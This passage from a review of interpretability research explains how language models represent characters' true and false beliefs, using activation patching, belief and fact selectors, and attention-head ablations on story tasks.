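One experiment gives particularly good evidence for the last two steps. The researchers ran the model on the original story, whose correct answer was "coffee", the second drink, and then on another story, whose correct answer was "tea", the first drink. They copied the activations at the last token from the second run into the first. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as if they had copied the word itself. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but the wrong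 answer for both stories. This result is hard to explain unless the activations at those layers mean something like "fetch the first drink".

#### When one character sees what another does

Suppose the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, and the question is what he believes the cup contains. The correct answer changes from "unknown" to "coffee", and the model needs a third lookback to produce it. It creates a mark at the sentence about observing, matches it with a copy at later tokens, and fetches information that adds Carla's action to what Bob knows.

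To test this, the researchers took activations from a story in which Bob could see Carla and put them into one in which he could not. Replacing the activations at the sentence about whether Bob could see Carla changed the answer only in layers 10 to 23. Replacing those at the question and the answer changed it only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, the researchers had to replace both sets to change the answer, as expected if the two copies of the mark have to match.

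The researchers think the model fetches Carla's order mark, but they can't be certain from a story with only two characters. When the story had three characters, three containers and three drinks, none of the three models they tested could reliably answer questions that depended on who had seen whom.

This step also seems to be a common source of errors. Prakash and colleagues tested 15 models with and without sentences about who could observe whom, and 14 were less accurate with the sentences included. Llama-3-70B-Instruct fell only from 95% to 92%, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 72% to 31%. The intervention experiments used only stories about which the models had answered correctly, so they show how the process works when it succeeds but not where it fails.

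#### What the BigToM check confirmed

Nothing in the story of Bob and Carla changes after a character has seen it, so each character is either right or uninformed. The evidence on false beliefs comes from a smaller check on BigToM stories, where Llama-3-70B-Instruct again used order marks and lookbacks in similar layers. When the researchers swapped activations between true-belief and false-belief stories, at the sentence about seeing and at the question, the model switched to the other answer in both directions.

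Prakash and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They couldn't repeat all their experiments because changing one element of a BigToM story often makes the rest incoherent. They also found that the model stored the same kind of information in different parts of its activations for the two sets of stories, so the check confirms only that the model uses a similar procedure for both.

### One store for the value and a separate selector

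A lookback can fetch what a character believes, but a story often includes a conflicting fact. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, examined how models keep the two apart. A typical text is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or "The cup is". Every model they tested this way usually completed the last of these with the real colour.

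The method searches for a subspace, a small set of directions in the activations, that controls the answer. If the researchers replace only this part of the activations with the same part from a text about another colour, the answer should change to that colour.

They found a subspace that stores the colour. When they trained it to control answers about Anna's belief, it also controlled answers about the facts, and vice versa. Averaged over the two cases, it controlled the kind of answer it wasn't trained on 95% as strongly as the kind it was trained on in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral-7B and 87% in OLMo-2-7B. The subspace therefore holds a colour but doesn't determine whether that colour is Anna's belief or the fact.

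In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe at the colour word could tell with 100% accuracy whether the colour came from the sentence about Anna or the one about reality. The probe alone would have suggested that the model separates the two, but the part of the representation at that word that controlled the answer did not separate them.

The model separates the belief from the facts at the end of the question, in what Steele and colleagues call a router, a part of the activations that selects whose view to report. To test this, they took the router from a second text about a different object and colour, for example someone's belief that a bowl is green, and copied it into the question about the cup. In every case the answer changed from red to blue, the colour Anna believes the cup to be, rather than to green. The copied part evidently carried an instruction to report the belief, but not the belief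 itself.

Models have separate selectors for beliefs and for facts, and using one in place of the other produced at most 28% of the effect. Models also rely on these selectors in ordinary runs. Removing the belief selector from OLMo-2-7B during such a run lowered its accuracy on Anna's belief from 96% to zero, and removing the fact selector lowered its accuracy on the facts from 100% to 2%. Removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

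#### Stated and inferred beliefs

Sometimes the model has to infer a belief from what a character saw. In these texts, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna paint it but doesn't see Ben do so. The model has to complete "Carol thinks the cup is".

Steele and colleagues trained one subspace on stated beliefs and another on inferred ones. In models without instruction training, each subspace controlled the other kind of belief 74% to 97% as strongly as its own, so these models store both kinds in much the same place. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the subspace for inferred beliefs controlled stated ones 89% as strongly, but the subspace for stated beliefs controlled inferred ones only 47% as strongly. The researchers suggest that instruction training enlarges the part of the representation used for working out a belief.

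A model apparently writes a stated belief straight into the store, but it has to look up what the character saw to infer a belief that isn't stated. When the belief had to be inferred, changing which painter Carol saw switched Qwen2.5-7B's answer to the other colour in 99% of cases, and two other models gave almost the same result. When the text stated the belief outright, adding a sentence about what the character saw left the answer unchanged in 95% to 100% of cases. The researchers say this is the same lookup that Prakash and colleagues found, but they tested it by changing the text and did not locate it in the network.

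BigToM stories with a stated initial belief combine the two routes. In an 80-item test of a simple version, GPT-4o-mini updated a character's stated belief 91% of the time when the character saw someone repaint the object, and kept it 84% of the time when the character missed the repainting. Models from 2023 did far worse on true beliefs after such a statement, so a direct route for stated beliefs doesn't by itself cause a reversal.

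#### What changes between 3 and 7 billion parameters

The painting stories vary the order of the two painters. Carol's belief is true if she sees whoever paints last and false if she sees whoever paints first. Steele and colleagues use the difference in accuracy between the two orders to detect a habit of naming the last colour mentioned, but this difference is therefore also true-belief accuracy minus false-belief accuracy.

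Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed this test, while three with 7 billion passed it in either order. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 87% but had a gap of 28 points. Pythia-2.8B was half as accurate when the belief was false. The researchers think both models tended to repeat the last colour. In these stories the last colour is also the real one, so the test can't distinguish repeating the last colour from answering with the real one.

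Some of the improvement with size comes from how the researchers prompted the models. With four solved examples in the prompt, a 3-billion-parameter model also reached 87%, regardless of order. When the text stated a belief and a conflicting fact, examples raised a 7-billion-parameter model to 95%, but they did not help the 3-billion-parameter model and made its answers about beliefs worse. The threshold is also specific to these tests, since OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters still gave the object's real location for nearly all moved-object stories that ended with "goes to get".

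#### Whether beliefs are special

The companion paper *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reports that models use much the same machinery for a flower's colour in a painting, yesterday or in a hypothetical situation. A subspace trained to select one of these contexts also controlled the others, with an effect 71% to 89% as strong as on its own context, depending on the model. Belief was not handled separately from the other contexts. Preschoolers similarly find the photograph test hard, although it involves no beliefs. For the models, as for children, the difficulty may lie in reporting anything that differs from the present facts, whether or not it involves a mind.

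### Do the facts get in the way?

If a model has separate mechanisms for beliefs and facts, one might interfere with the other. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) describes a system of AI agents that designs and runs experiments on language models. One of its experiments tested for this interference in Pythia-1B. The prompts state a belief that conflicts with general knowledge. For instance, James believes that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. The model has to say either what James believes or where the final really is.

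The system found one attention head that matters most for reporting James's belief and three that matter for keeping to the facts. The table shows the percentage accuracy after the system disabled them.

| Attention heads disabled | What James believes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 78 |
| The belief head | 34 | 71 |
| The three fact heads | 100 | 21 |

With the fact heads disabled, the model always reported James's belief. The facts had apparently been interfering, much as the curse of knowledge would predict. But the model also got most questions about the facts wrong, and its average over the two kinds of question fell from 82% to about 61%. It may simply have been repeating the city it had just read. As with steering, removing the influence of the facts raised the false-belief score without necessarily making the model better at distinguishing James's belief from the facts.

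Pythia-1B also learned the two abilities at different times. It could already report stated beliefs well by step 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, but it learned later and more gradually to keep to the facts when someone believed otherwise. Three-year-olds have the opposite difficulty, as their answers about Ellie's cup showed. Pythia-1B may have learned the abilities in this order only because language models learn to copy more easily than to recall facts.

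### Which steps a false belief requires

In the forward version of Noor's story, correct reasoning takes the same steps whether or not she saw the swap. The model has to keep the pitcher's old and new contents separate, determine whether Noor saw the change, select her view and retrieve the matching word. The BigToM check supports this because swapping the activations that represent what a character saw changed the answer in both directions. The two cases differ in what happens when a step fails.

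If the model fails to select Noor's view, it will probably name the almond milk, since it usually answers with the real state when a question mentions nobody's view. It therefore needs a working selector to answer false-belief questions correctly, but not true-belief questions, where the character's belief matches the real state.

Failing to look up what Noor saw may have the opposite effect. In the story of Bob and Carla, the model ties each drink to the person who poured it and uses an extra lookback to add what one character saw the other do. If it processes Noor's story the same way, it first ties her to the oat milk and must then retrieve her coworker's action to assign her the true belief. If that lookback fails, the model leaves her with the old belief, which is correct only if she missed the swap.

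| Step that fails | Likely answer | If Noor saw the swap | If she missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping old and new contents apart | Either | Often wrong | Often wrong |
| Adding what Noor saw her coworker do | Oat milk | Wrong | Right by luck |
| Selecting Noor's view over the facts | Almond milk | Right by luck | Wrong |
| Fetching the chosen word | Unpredictable | Often wrong | Often wrong |

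This would explain why the gap between true-belief and false-belief scores can be positive or negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model fails to select the character's view in 30% of stories, fails to add what she saw in another 10%, and makes no other mistakes. It scores 90% on true beliefs and 70% on false ones, a gap of 20 points. If the two failure rates are swapped, the gap is −20. Mistral's errors on BigToM would then come mostly from failing to select the character's view, and o1-preview's errors on the reworded ToMi stories mostly from failing to add what the character saw. Thought-tracing fits this explanation, because it makes a model write down what each character perceived, and it raised true-belief scores on ToMi.

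However, the experiments do not fully establish this explanation. Nobody has traced these steps in stories that a model gets wrong, and the studies cover different models and mostly different texts. Interference from the facts, as in the experiments with adults, may also make false beliefs harder to reason about, even when the model can carry out every step.

These studies also do not measure the difficulty of backward inference inside a network. Hu and Zhu measured it only through models' answers. The experiments on lookbacks and selectors used texts that state either the belief or what the character saw, but backward stories leave both out.

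The closest evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who applied steering directions found with forward belief questions to backward ones. Mistral's false-belief score rose from 22% to 38%, but its true-belief score fell from 91% to 73%. Its joint score rose only from 16% to 22%, compared with 41% when the directions came from backward stories. Mistral seems to represent belief in partly the same way for both kinds of question, but most of the false-belief gain from the forward directions came from a shift towards the original-state answer.

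A more direct experiment would use pairs of backward stories that differ only in Noor's action. Researchers could swap the activations at the action and record the layer at which the answer starts to change, then do the same for the sentence about seeing in the forward versions. If backward inference needs additional steps, the information about Noor's belief should reach the end of the question in a later layer than it does in the forward stories. They could also insert the mark for "did not see" from a forward story into a backward one. If that changed the answer in the same way as changing Noor's action, the model would probably be inferring what she saw and using that to infer what she believes.
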